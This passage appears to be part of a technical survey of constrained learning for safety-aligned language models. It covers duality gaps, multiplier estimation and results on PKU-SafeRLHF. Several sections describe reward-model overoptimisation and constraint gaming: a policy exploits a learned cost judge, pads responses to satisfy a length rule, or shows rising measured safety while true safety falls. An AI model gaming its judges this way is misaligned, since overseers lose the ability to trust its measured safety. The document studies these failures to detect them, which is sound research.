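In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) study a broader problem in which a policy takes many actions in sequence. Each requirement sets a minimum for a total reward in which later steps count for less. They prove that the duality gap over all policies is zero if the rewards are bounded and strict feasibility holds.

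The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action. A policy's total reward is linear in these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares is also the occupation measure of some policy. The problem is therefore a linear program in the shares, although it is nonconvex in the policy.

Suppose one policy spends 10% of its time at a junction and always turns left there, while another spends 30% of its time there and always turns right. An equal mixture spends 20% of its time at the junction, 5% turning left and 15% turning right. A single policy can reproduce this by turning left on a quarter of its visits and, everywhere else, weighting the two policies' choices by how much time each spends there.

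The hand-worked example had a gap of 0.5 because no single model could choose between models A and B by coin flip. A single language model can do this because it samples its responses, so it doesn't need a stored collection of models. However, half of its responses would still be the ones A would give.

Sampling also makes yes-or-no requirements easier to train on. The share of responses that break a rule is linear in the policy's probabilities, so training doesn't need a smooth approximation of it. This holds only if the deployed model samples in the same way. A model that breaks a rule in 60% of sampled responses to a prompt might break it every time if it always gives its most likely response.

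The zero-gap result also depends on known dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is positive when the policy must meet its requirement in the worst of several possible environments, but zero when only one environment is possible.

A network can represent only some policies, which can introduce error in the dual value. Paternain and colleagues bound this error by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to rewards at each step, provided the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, arises because small errors in each action change which states the policy visits later. The bound is correct for the average reward per step, but their problem uses total reward,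 which requires a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

They also tested the effect of ε in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The agent's policy was a table of action probabilities, and merging neighbouring squares made the table coarser. Coarser tables had larger duality gaps, and the coarsest could not represent a successful route. Merging squares also hides the agent's exact position from the policy, so the experiment changed the policy's information as well as its capacity.

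### Finding the multiplier before training

Even with a zero gap, dual ascent can still alternate between A and B, which tie at the best multiplier. The KL penalty breaks this tie. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the fact that the Lagrangian then has a single minimiser for each multiplier λ:

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp[(r(y) + λs(y))/β].

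Each response y keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and safety score. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian gives the dual function for a single prompt:

d(λ) = −β ln E_ref[exp((r + λ(s − E_ref[s] − b))/β)].

With many prompts, d(λ) is the average of these values, with E_ref[s] still taken over all prompts. The expectation uses only the reference model's own responses, so Huang and colleagues can find the best multiplier before training. They sample responses from the reference model, score them, maximise d(λ) and then train the chatbot once on the combined score r + λs. The best multipliers are unique if the problem is strictly feasible, the scores are bounded and no weighted sum of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone.

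*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with one prompt and two responses. The unsafe response has a reward of 1 and the safe one a reward of 0. The model may give the unsafe response at most 30% of the time, which is exactly how often the reference model gives it, and β is 0.05.

The best multiplier is λ = 1, at which the formula returns the reference model. The model gives the unsafe response 54% of the time at λ = 0.95 and 76% at λ = 0.9. With a penalty ten times stronger, the rate at λ = 0.95 is 32%. When the penalty is weak, the multiplier therefore has to be very accurate, even if the model can represent every policy.

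### The parametrisation gap

The formula for π_λ assumes that the chatbot can represent any policy. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when it cannot. The paper's parametrisation gap, ν, is the error in approximating policies with the network. For every policy, there must be a single setting of the network's weights that approximates it this closely. On every prompt, the differences between the network's response probabilities and the policy's, summed over all responses, must be at most ν, and the network's KL divergence from the reference must be within ν of the policy's.

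Let M be the largest possible size of a score and Λ the sum of the relevant multipliers. The duality gap is then at most

(M + β + MΛ)ν,

which has the same form as the bound Mν(1 + Λ) from the COMPAS discussion, plus a term for the KL penalty. For a minimiser of the Lagrangian at the network's best multipliers, each average safety score differs from that of the ideal policy by at most

2√[(L + L²/μ)(M + β + MΛ)ν].

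L is the dual function's largest curvature, and μ is its smallest curvature at the ideal multipliers. If M, Λ, L and μ are all 1 and β is 0.1, a parametrisation gap of 0.01 limits the duality gap to 0.021 but allows a violation of up to 0.41. As in the theorem of Elenter and colleagues, the violation can shrink much more slowly than the duality gap.

ν cannot be small if it has to cover every policy, because there are more policies than a network has settings. For N prompts, there are 2^N policies that answer each prompt with one of two fixed replies. Any two of these policies are at the maximum distance of 2 on some prompt, so no network can be less than 1 away from both. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(112 billion) settings, so with more than 112 billion possible prompts, some policy is at least 1 away from every setting. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10¹⁵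 five-word prompts. ν is therefore at least 1, which makes the bound on the duality gap larger than the largest score.

Zhang and colleagues defend a small ν by noting that overparameterised language models are universal approximators and that alignment usually keeps a model close to its reference. Their proofs need a much weaker assumption, because they apply the approximation only to policies of the form π_λ. The network therefore only has to represent the reference model reweighted by the two judges' scores, which is a far more predictable target than an arbitrary list of replies.

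Small errors can still add up over a long response. If the probabilities are off by 0.001 at each of 500 tokens, the distance between the distributions over whole responses can reach 0.5. The chatbot's total size also doesn't determine ν if training adjusts only part of the chatbot. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training could change each adjusted weight matrix only by adding a matrix of rank 8. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix then has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

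### Results with seven-billion-parameter models

The one-shot method computes its multiplier for an ideal policy, and the trained network may need a different one. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from the one-shot multiplier and update it three more times. In each round, they sample 64 responses from the current model to each of 600 prompts, measure the average safety score, adjust the multiplier and train for another pass through the data. Aligning one model this way takes about six hours, compared with three and a half for the one-shot method.

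They tested both methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. The reference, reward and cost models each had about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average gains over the reference model on test prompts.

| Required safety gain | Safety, iterative | Safety, one-shot | Helpfulness, iterative | Helpfulness, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
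| 4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

The iterative method reached six of the seven targets and the one-shot method reached two. The iterative models were also more helpful at every target. The 95% intervals for the iterative method extend below the target at targets of 3, 6 and 7, so those successes are uncertain. The first two rows for the iterative method match to three decimal places, including the intervals, and may describe the same model.

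The theory does not predict this advantage. Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on the one-shot method's violation. With the constants used above, that bound is 0.20, half the bound for the iterative method.

Another experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to achieve minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour, using 14 different pairs of minimums. They describe the constraints as generally satisfied, but in their detailed results the models met both minimums in only seven of the 14 cases. Five of the seven misses were smaller than 0.08.

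The model trained with both limits set to 1 gained 1.08 in harmlessness and 1.21 in humour, just enough to satisfy all 14 pairs of limits. The same network could therefore have met the limits in the runs that missed them, but training failed to find suitable weights. Similarly, on PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained for a safety gain of 4 reached only 3.5, while the one trained for 5 reached 5.8 and was also more helpful. A larger network might have been easier to train, but these failures don't show that the existing one was too small.

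### Oscillation with no shortage of capacity

Li and colleagues make a similar point with a two-response example in which a single parameter can set the probability of the unsafe response to any value between 0 and 1. Capacity is therefore not a limitation, but standard alternating updates still fail to converge when the step sizes for the parameter and the multiplier are both 0.6.

Their remedy anticipates the next update. The practical version replaces the current constraint value in the multiplier update with twice that value minus the previous one. If the constraint value has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6, for example, the update uses 0.2 instead of 0.6, so the multiplier rises less when the violation is already shrinking.

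When the optimization is over all policies, the last policy provably approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. For a network, the last policy approaches only a neighbourhood of the best policy that the network can represent, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on errors in the computed updates. Since the comparison is with the network's own best policy, the theorem does not measure what a richer network would gain.

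Li and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter chatbot on PKU-SafeRLHF with the same reward and cost models. Their method satisfied the safety constraint, while standard training ended with worse safety scores. They deliberately chose large step sizes that made standard training unstable, so the comparison shows that their method is more robust, but not that a well-tuned standard run would fail.

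### Database queries checked by rules

*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham et al., 2025) trains language models to turn questions into database queries without using a learned cost model. The reward is 1 if the query returns the right result. Five rules must each hold in at least 95% of responses. They include requirements that the query run, the format be correct and the response meet a minimum length. The paper's bound on the duality gap is again (M + β + MΛ)ν.

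*ConstrainedSQL* describes training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On the test set of Spider, a standard benchmark, the larger model answered 86.7% of questions correctly and the smaller one 81.3%. Of these language-model studies, this comes closest to testing the effect of capacity, but it compares the two models only on accuracy. Its training curves show how often responses obeyed the rules without comparing the two models.

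Checking requirements with rules avoids the errors of a learned judge, but a model can still satisfy a rule without fulfilling its purpose, for example by padding a response to reach a minimum length.

### Who judged the constraint

| Experiment | Trained model | Constraint satisfaction compared across sizes? | Judge of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (Paternain and colleagues) | Table of probabilities | No, only the duality gap | The simulation |
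| PKU-SafeRLHF (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | No | The cost model used in training |
| HH-RLHF (Zhang and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | No | The scoring models used in training |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Li and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | No | The cost model used in training |
| Database queries (Chen and colleagues) | 3 and 7 billion parameters | No, only accuracy | Fixed rules |

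None of these experiments shows whether a larger language model violates a fixed safety constraint less often. A direct test would be to train models of several sizes with the same data, judges and limit, and report the safety gains of each. Varying the rank of the weight changes instead would take fewer resources, since it leaves the underlying chatbot unchanged.

The experiments on safety also used the training judge to decide whether a model had met its limit. Zhang and colleagues used a second judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, to compare responses from the iterative and one-shot models. It usually rated the iterative models higher on both helpfulness and safety. On 100 harmful requests from a separate collection, it favoured the iterative models on safety at every limit. The advantage is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the cost model, but preferring one response to another does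 not show that either model achieved the required gain. Neither team asked people to rate the trained models' responses.

Average scores can also hide large differences between responses. When the required gain was 7, the one-shot model gained 6.5 and the iterative model gained 7.1. When asked how to launder money without detection, the one-shot model listed nine methods, while the iterative model declined in a rather muddled reply. Zhang and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such responses occur.

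### Overoptimising a learned judge

In 2022, before these constrained experiments, Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can exploit a learned reward. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on the small models' scores and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

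The gold score first rose and then fell as training moved the policy away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from that starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

d(a − c log d),

where a and c are fitted constants. Larger reward models had a smaller c, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparison data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

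The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to peak much earlier. They caution that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend, and that policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model might behave differently.

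In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy achieved at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they note this result may depend on the training settings. The KL penalty in constrained alignment can therefore make the multiplier easier to find without making the judge harder to exploit.

Later work has extended these laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grows roughly as

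√min(log M, K),

where M is now the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit without more comparisons. Because of the logarithm, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises this ceiling by only about 41%. The law held across the model sizes tested.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) applies constraints to the problem named in its title. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that this kind of training may fail to converge.

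A cost model in a constraint can be exploited in the same way as a reward, because training maximises r + λs. A stricter limit usually needs a larger λ, which increases the reward for exploiting the cost model's errors. In the simplest case that Gao and colleagues analyse, the errors are independent of the true score and both are normally distributed. If the errors have a quarter of the true score's variance, selecting responses by measured safety yields a true gain of only 80% of the measured one, so a user who needs a true gain of 5 must require a measured gain of 6.25. If true safety can also fall, as the gold score that stood in for the true score did in their experiments, a strict enough limit could make the chatbot less safe while its measured safety continued to rise.

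## Which assumptions can be checked on a deep network

The duality theorems are useful for a trained model only if their assumptions hold with reasonable constants, and few of those constants can be learned from a training run. Chamon and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant M (the limit on how fast the losses change with the model's outputs), the estimation error ζ and the approximation error ν "often hard to estimate", yet their algorithm's step size and running time depend on all three. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, M is 1, both errors are 0.01 and the best multiplier for a single constraint is 2. Their guarantee for the algorithm then requires a step size of at most 0.02 and 10,001 rounds, each of which trains the network almost to a global minimum. Practitioners instead choose the step size and number of rounds by trial and error.

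| Assumption | Can a user verify it? | Can a user refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity in the outputs | Yes, from the formula of the loss | Yes, from the formula |
| No point masses in the inputs (no single input has positive probability) | No | Yes, with repeated inputs |
| Strict feasibility | Yes, with one suitable model | Rarely |
| Bounded multipliers | Yes, once strict feasibility has a known margin | Rarely |
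| Independent constraint gradients | No, because the ideal solution is unknown | Sometimes, from the formulas |
| Small ζ | Only for simple models or very large samples | Yes, with one overfitted model |
| Small ν | Only for special architectures | Sometimes, by counting |
| Gluing (the reference space contains every splice of its functions) | Not for an ordinary network | Yes, by a counting argument |
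| Near-exact minimisation of the Lagrangian | Only in special cases | Yes, with a better model |

### Losses, data and constraints

Squared error is strongly convex in the outputs. Cross-entropy is too if the output is a probability, but its slope grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero, which breaks other conditions in the theorem of Elenter and colleagues. Keeping every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 restores those conditions with M = 100 and β = 10,000. Guaranteeing a violation below 0.1 would then require ν to be about 2 × 10⁻²², assuming one constraint, multipliers that sum to 2 and all other constants equal to 1. The slopes stay small if the outputs are instead taken to be the scores that the network converts into probabilities, but the divergence constraint from the COMPAS experiment is not convex in those scores.

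The assumption of no point masses matters only for nonconvex losses, and it is strictly false for digital data, which can take only finitely many values. COMPAS records, for example, consist largely of categories and whole numbers, so two defendants can have identical inputs. The violation may have little effect, because by the Shapley–Folkman lemma a problem with m constraints needs a mixture of outputs on at most m + 1 distinct inputs. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, choosing a single output for each of those inputs changes every average by at most m + 1 times the probability of the most common input. With four constraints and no input more common than 0.1%, each average changes by at most 0.005.

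Strict feasibility is easier to establish because one strictly feasible model is enough to prove it. For COMPAS, the network that always predicts 50% is such a model. For other constraints, a user can train a model to minimize the largest constraint value, ignoring the main loss, and then test it on new examples. If the average constraint value is −0.10 on 1,000 new examples, the true margin is at least 0.061 with 95% confidence. When the main loss lies between 0 and 1, the best multipliers then sum to at most 1/0.061, or about 16.

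Failure to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists, since a better search might succeed. Chamon and colleagues' bound on the duality gap requires a margin of more than Mν, which is unknown. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the margin depends on the data distribution as well as on the losses and the model. A sample size that depends on the margin therefore cannot be universal, and they argue that this also applies to earlier guarantees for constrained learning.

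Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement of independent constraint gradients is "not straightforward to satisfy at first sight". It covers all the constraints, including those with slack, and one of the most common fairness requirements fails it. Suppose the difference between two groups' average scores must stay between −0.05 and 0.05. This takes two constraints with opposite gradients, which are never independent. *AL-CoLe* avoids the problem by requiring independence only among constraints that hold with equality, since the difference cannot equal both limits at once. The paper calls its gradient and curvature conditions "less transparent" than the others and says that researchers typically assume them.

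Strict limits can also make the gradients very small. When the divergence between two predictions near 50% is 0.001, its slope with respect to either prediction is only about 0.09, and the slope is zero when the divergence is zero. For the COMPAS constraints, the constant σ is therefore on the order of 0.1 at best. The bound on the violation has σ in a denominator, so it is several times larger than it would be with σ = 1.

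### The size of ζ and ν

Chamon and colleagues give a formula for ζ in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way. For a class with a VC dimension of one million and a sample of 50,000, the formula gives a ζ of about 15 for a loss of at most 1. The formula gives a worst-case value, so the true ζ may still be small.

A single overfitted model gives a lower bound on ζ, because ζ is a maximum over the model class. The wide CelebA networks missed no blond men in training but missed more than 40% of them in new photographs, so ζ for that group's error rate was at least 0.4.

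*AL-CoLe* removes ν from the theory but not ζ. With an augmented Lagrangian of penalty strength α, its bound on the error in the main loss is

(2 + Λ)ζ + αmζ²,

where Λ bounds the sum of the multipliers. For one constraint, Λ = 2 and α = 10, this is 0.041 when ζ is 0.01 and 3.2 when ζ is 0.4.

ν is harder to pin down from either side. Universal approximation guarantees that some network is large enough, but it does not give the ν of a particular one. Training a network on a difficult function and failing does not settle the matter either, since the right weights may exist and training may have missed them.

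Networks that average parallel branches are an exception if the reference space is the closed convex hull of the model class, meaning all weighted averages of its models and the limits of those averages. Any function in the hull is an average over a possibly infinite collection of branches, or a limit of such averages. If each branch has a single output between −1 and 1, averaging I branches drawn at random from the collection gives a typical error of at most 1/√I, so some set of I branches has an error no larger than that.

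With 10,000 branches, ν is therefore at most 0.01, which is too large to give a useful bound on the violation in the earlier worked table. The bound in that table fell below 0.01 when ν was one millionth, and this argument guarantees a ν that small only with a trillion branches. The true ν may be much smaller, but a user has no general way to find out.

### Gluing conflicts with finite VC dimension

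For nonconvex losses, Chamon and colleagues assume gluing. A splice of two functions equals one of them on some inputs and the other on the rest, and gluing means that every splice of two functions in the closed convex hull of the model class is also in the hull. Their learning guarantee also requires the model class to have a finite VC dimension or a similar limit on its complexity. They note that the hull generally has an infinite VC dimension even when the class does not. But the guarantee also requires each function in the hull to have a model within ν of it, and a counting argument shows that ν cannot be small under these conditions.

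1. Take two functions in the hull whose outputs differ by D on average. If the inputs have no point masses, we can divide them into K parts that each contribute D/K to this difference.
2. Each string of K binary digits defines a glued function, which equals the first function on the parts marked 0 and the second on the parts marked 1. If two strings differ in h places, their functions are hD/K apart.
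3. For K of at least 8, there are at least 2^(K/8) strings that all differ from one another in at least K/8 places. To see this, pick strings one at a time and discard every string that is too close to one already picked. Each pick removes at most 2^(0.55K) of the 2^K strings, so at least 2^(0.45K) picks are possible. The hull therefore contains at least 2^(K/8) functions that are pairwise D/8 apart. That is 1,024 functions for K = 80 and more than 10³⁰ for K = 800.
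4. Replace each of these functions with a model within ν of it. The models are at least D/8 − 2ν apart, which is positive if ν is below D/16.
5. Clip the models' outputs to the range of the two original functions, which brings no model further from the function it replaces. A class with finite VC dimension contains only a limited number of functions that far apart, and the limit does not depend on K. A large enough K exceeds it.

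So ν must be at least D/16. The VC dimension in step 5 concerns the outputs at every threshold, whereas Chamon and colleagues define it using the losses. The two agree for losses that steadily rise or fall with the output, as most classification losses do. The argument does not apply to a loss that takes the same value for both original functions.

When the outputs are bounded, the conflict does not depend on ν. A finite VC dimension then means that, for any tolerance, some finite set of models comes within that tolerance of every model in the class. Weighted averages of those models come equally close to every function in the hull, and rounding the weights leaves only finitely many averages. The hull therefore cannot contain an unlimited number of well-separated functions, which gluing would produce. A ReLU network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, and so does any network with finite-precision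 weights, because it has finitely many settings. If such a network has bounded outputs and can represent at least two different functions, its hull does not permit gluing.

Gluing holds again if we compare the network with a larger space, such as all functions with outputs between 0 and 1. But that space contains the constant functions 0 and 1, so D is 1 and ν is at least 0.0625. With M = 1 and Λ = 2, the bound on the duality gap is at least 0.19. Strict feasibility would also require a margin above 0.0625, which is impossible when the limit is 0.05, because a loss that is never negative can be at most 0.05 below it. Adding neurons does not help as long as the VC dimension stays finite.

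The conflict does not arise for convex losses, because Chamon and colleagues' bound does not need gluing in that case. Elenter and colleagues also assume a compact reference space. Such a space cannot contain an unlimited number of well-separated functions, so a network with enough neurons can make ν small throughout it.

Rahimi and colleagues avoid the conflict for nonconvex losses by letting the learner's functions grow more complex as the sample grows, so no fixed class has to come close to every glued function. But the sample size needed then depends on the unknown distribution, and they prove that no single sample size suffices for every distribution, even without constraints. Their feasibility guarantee also depends on the closure–realisation gap and on how minimisers found on samples behave in the limit, and a user cannot determine either from a single training run.

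### Why a training run does not certify the gap

Proving that the duality gap is small requires an upper bound on the constrained optimum and a lower bound on the dual optimum. The loss of any feasible model gives the upper bound. The lower bound requires a proof that, for some choice of multipliers, no model has a Lagrangian below a certain value. Training gives only the Lagrangian of the trained model, which may be far above the minimum.

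Models A, B and C from the hand-worked example show how this can mislead. Suppose C's loss is 0.6 and training at a multiplier of 0.5 gets stuck at C. The Lagrangian at C is 0.6, which is also the loss of the best feasible model found, so the gap appears to be zero. But A and B have a Lagrangian of 0.5, so the true gap is 0.1.

Proving that a gap exists is just as hard, because it requires proving that no feasible model has a loss below some value. But the dual optimum can be no higher than the loss of the best random mixture of saved models that satisfies the constraints on average. For A, B and C, that mixture is the coin flip between A and B, with a loss of 0.5. If the best mixture has a much lower loss than the best feasible saved model, either the gap is substantial or training has missed a good feasible model. This comparison takes little extra work. Cotter and colleagues saved 100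 evenly spaced models from each run and searched for the best mixture of them.

Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are an exception. If the main loss is never negative, the dual optimum is at least zero, because setting every multiplier to zero gives a dual value of at least zero. So if a network satisfies its constraints on the training data with a main loss of 0.01, the duality gap on that data is at most 0.01. This bound guarantees nothing about how the network performs on new photographs, as the wide CelebA networks showed.

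In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) try to provide the missing proof of near-exact minimisation. They fix a network's architecture, data and objective, then try to build a better network by methods such as refitting some of its layers or restarting training. If one of these networks has a loss of 0.30 and the original has 0.35, the original is at least 0.05 above the minimum. Failure to find a better network does not by itself prove that the original is near the minimum. The paper gives a ReLU example in which training solves for the best output layer infinitely often but still converges to a point that is not a global minimum.

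An upper limit on the remaining error requires proof that the attempted improvements cover every relevant direction. For squared loss, Yeganegi and colleagues derived such limits from the improvements achieved. They tested the limits on an 18-layer network that learned to imitate a model, a problem whose optimum they knew. Eight kinds of attempt covered all 240 output directions they examined, and the resulting limits were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true error.

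A bound of this kind could help certify a duality gap. If a network's Lagrangian is 0.35 and is provably within 0.03 of the minimum, the dual optimum is at least 0.32. The squared-loss results might extend to minimizing a main squared error with caps on subgroups' squared errors, because the Lagrangian is then a reweighted squared error. Fairness constraints on yes-or-no decisions do not have this form.

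For some networks, theory guarantees a global minimum without such an audit. Yeganegi and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Akiyama for one training procedure on fully connected regression networks. The theorem requires an activation function whose slope stays above some positive number, which excludes ReLU and tanh.

Checking is easier on convex problems. *Fenchel-Young Duality Gaps* (2026) gives a certificate that anyone can compute at any step of a regularised convex program, with any optimiser, including Muon and Lion-K. The paper distinguishes this use of Muon and Lion-K from their usual one, training deep networks, where the objective is nonconvex and the certificate does not apply.

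### Testing one model on untouched data

A user who wants to know whether one particular model meets its constraint needs none of these constants. Suppose that the constrained loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the n test examples are independent draws from the population where the model will operate. With probability 1 − δ, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most

√[ln(1/δ) / 2n].

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.039 for a network of any size, because the test concerns one model chosen in advance, whereas ζ covers every model in the class. If the limit is 0.10, the model passes if its measured loss is at most 0.061.

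The test data must be separate from the data used to fit the weights, set the multipliers or choose when to stop. If a user picks the best of several models on the same test data, the margin has to account for all of them.

| Test at 95% confidence | Margin |
|---|---|
| One model, 1,000 examples | 0.039 |
| One model, 15,000 examples | 0.010 |
| Best of 10 models, 1,000 examples | 0.051 |
| Best of 400 saved models, 1,000 examples | 0.067 |
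| One model, a group with 90 examples | 0.13 |

The last row corresponds to the blond men in a random sample of 10,000 CelebA photographs. Strict limits also take many examples to test. A margin of 0.001, the size of the COMPAS limit, would take about 1.5 million, although methods that account for a loss's small variance need fewer.

For a requirement on individual inputs, the natural quantity to measure is the share of inputs that break the limit. If none of 1,000 test inputs breaks it, that share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, though rare inputs can still break the limit by a large amount.

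The intended property needs a separate test with a measure not used in training. The largest error in a measure over all possible models (δ in the discussion of faulty rewards) cannot be observed directly, but people could rate a random sample of one finished model's responses for harmfulness. With 300 ratings between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.071. The ratings can reveal gaming that the training judge missed, but only if the raters can recognise the harm.

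### Reading multipliers and oscillations

A failed test does not show why the model violates its constraint, but the multipliers offer some clues. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means no model can satisfy its constraint. It may also mean training is too slow or the step size is too large. Growth over part of a run is weak evidence, since the multiplier in Chamon and colleagues' image-classification run climbed steeply before falling almost to zero.

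Cotter and colleagues use a version in which the main loss also has a weight and all the weights sum to one. When the constraints are hard to satisfy, the weight on the main loss shrinks towards zero. If some model meets every constraint by a margin γ, the main loss varies by at most B, and estimation and training errors are negligible, the average weight on the main loss is at least γ/(γ + B). So if B = 1 and the average weight is 0.02, no model would have a margin much above 0.02. For a large network, the estimation error may not be negligible, which would weaken this inference.

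A multiplier near zero can be equally misleading, because memorising the training data also drives it down. A user should therefore plot the constraint value on validation data beside the multiplier.

Oscillation has several possible causes, and changing one setting at a time helps separate them. On the curved trade-off from the COMPAS discussion, a smaller step size stops the oscillation. With only models A and B, a smaller step size reduces the swings in the multiplier, but the constraint value still jumps between 1 and −1. Ramirez and colleagues identify a third cause, which is that small batches give noisy estimates of the constraints. Larger batches should reduce this noise.

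Comparing the ordinary Lagrangian with the augmented Lagrangian is also useful because the network's capacity stays the same. Hounie and colleagues found that the augmented version performed better in their fine-tuning experiments, which suggests that the ordinary method was limiting the result, through either a duality gap or unstable training.

### Training a ladder of widths

The most direct way to study capacity is to train networks of several widths with the same inputs, examples and limits. The optimiser's settings should be tuned separately at each width, since a step size that suits a narrow network may make a wide one oscillate. Each width also needs several runs. If results at each width have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two widths' five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

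| Pattern as width grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Violations fall on both training and new data | Better approximation or easier training |
| Violations fall on training data only | Estimation error |
| Violations persist on training data | Unstable training, tied minimisers or an unattainable limit |
| Measured violations fall while an independent measure worsens | Constraint gaming |

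Suppose a wide network meets the limit and a narrow one does not. To help tell whether the narrow network lacks capacity or was poorly trained, the user can train it to imitate the wide network's outputs and then measure its constraint values on new data. If the imitation meets the limit with a similar main loss, the narrow network had enough capacity and the original training failed to find suitable weights. If the imitation fails, the cause remains uncertain, because training may have failed again.
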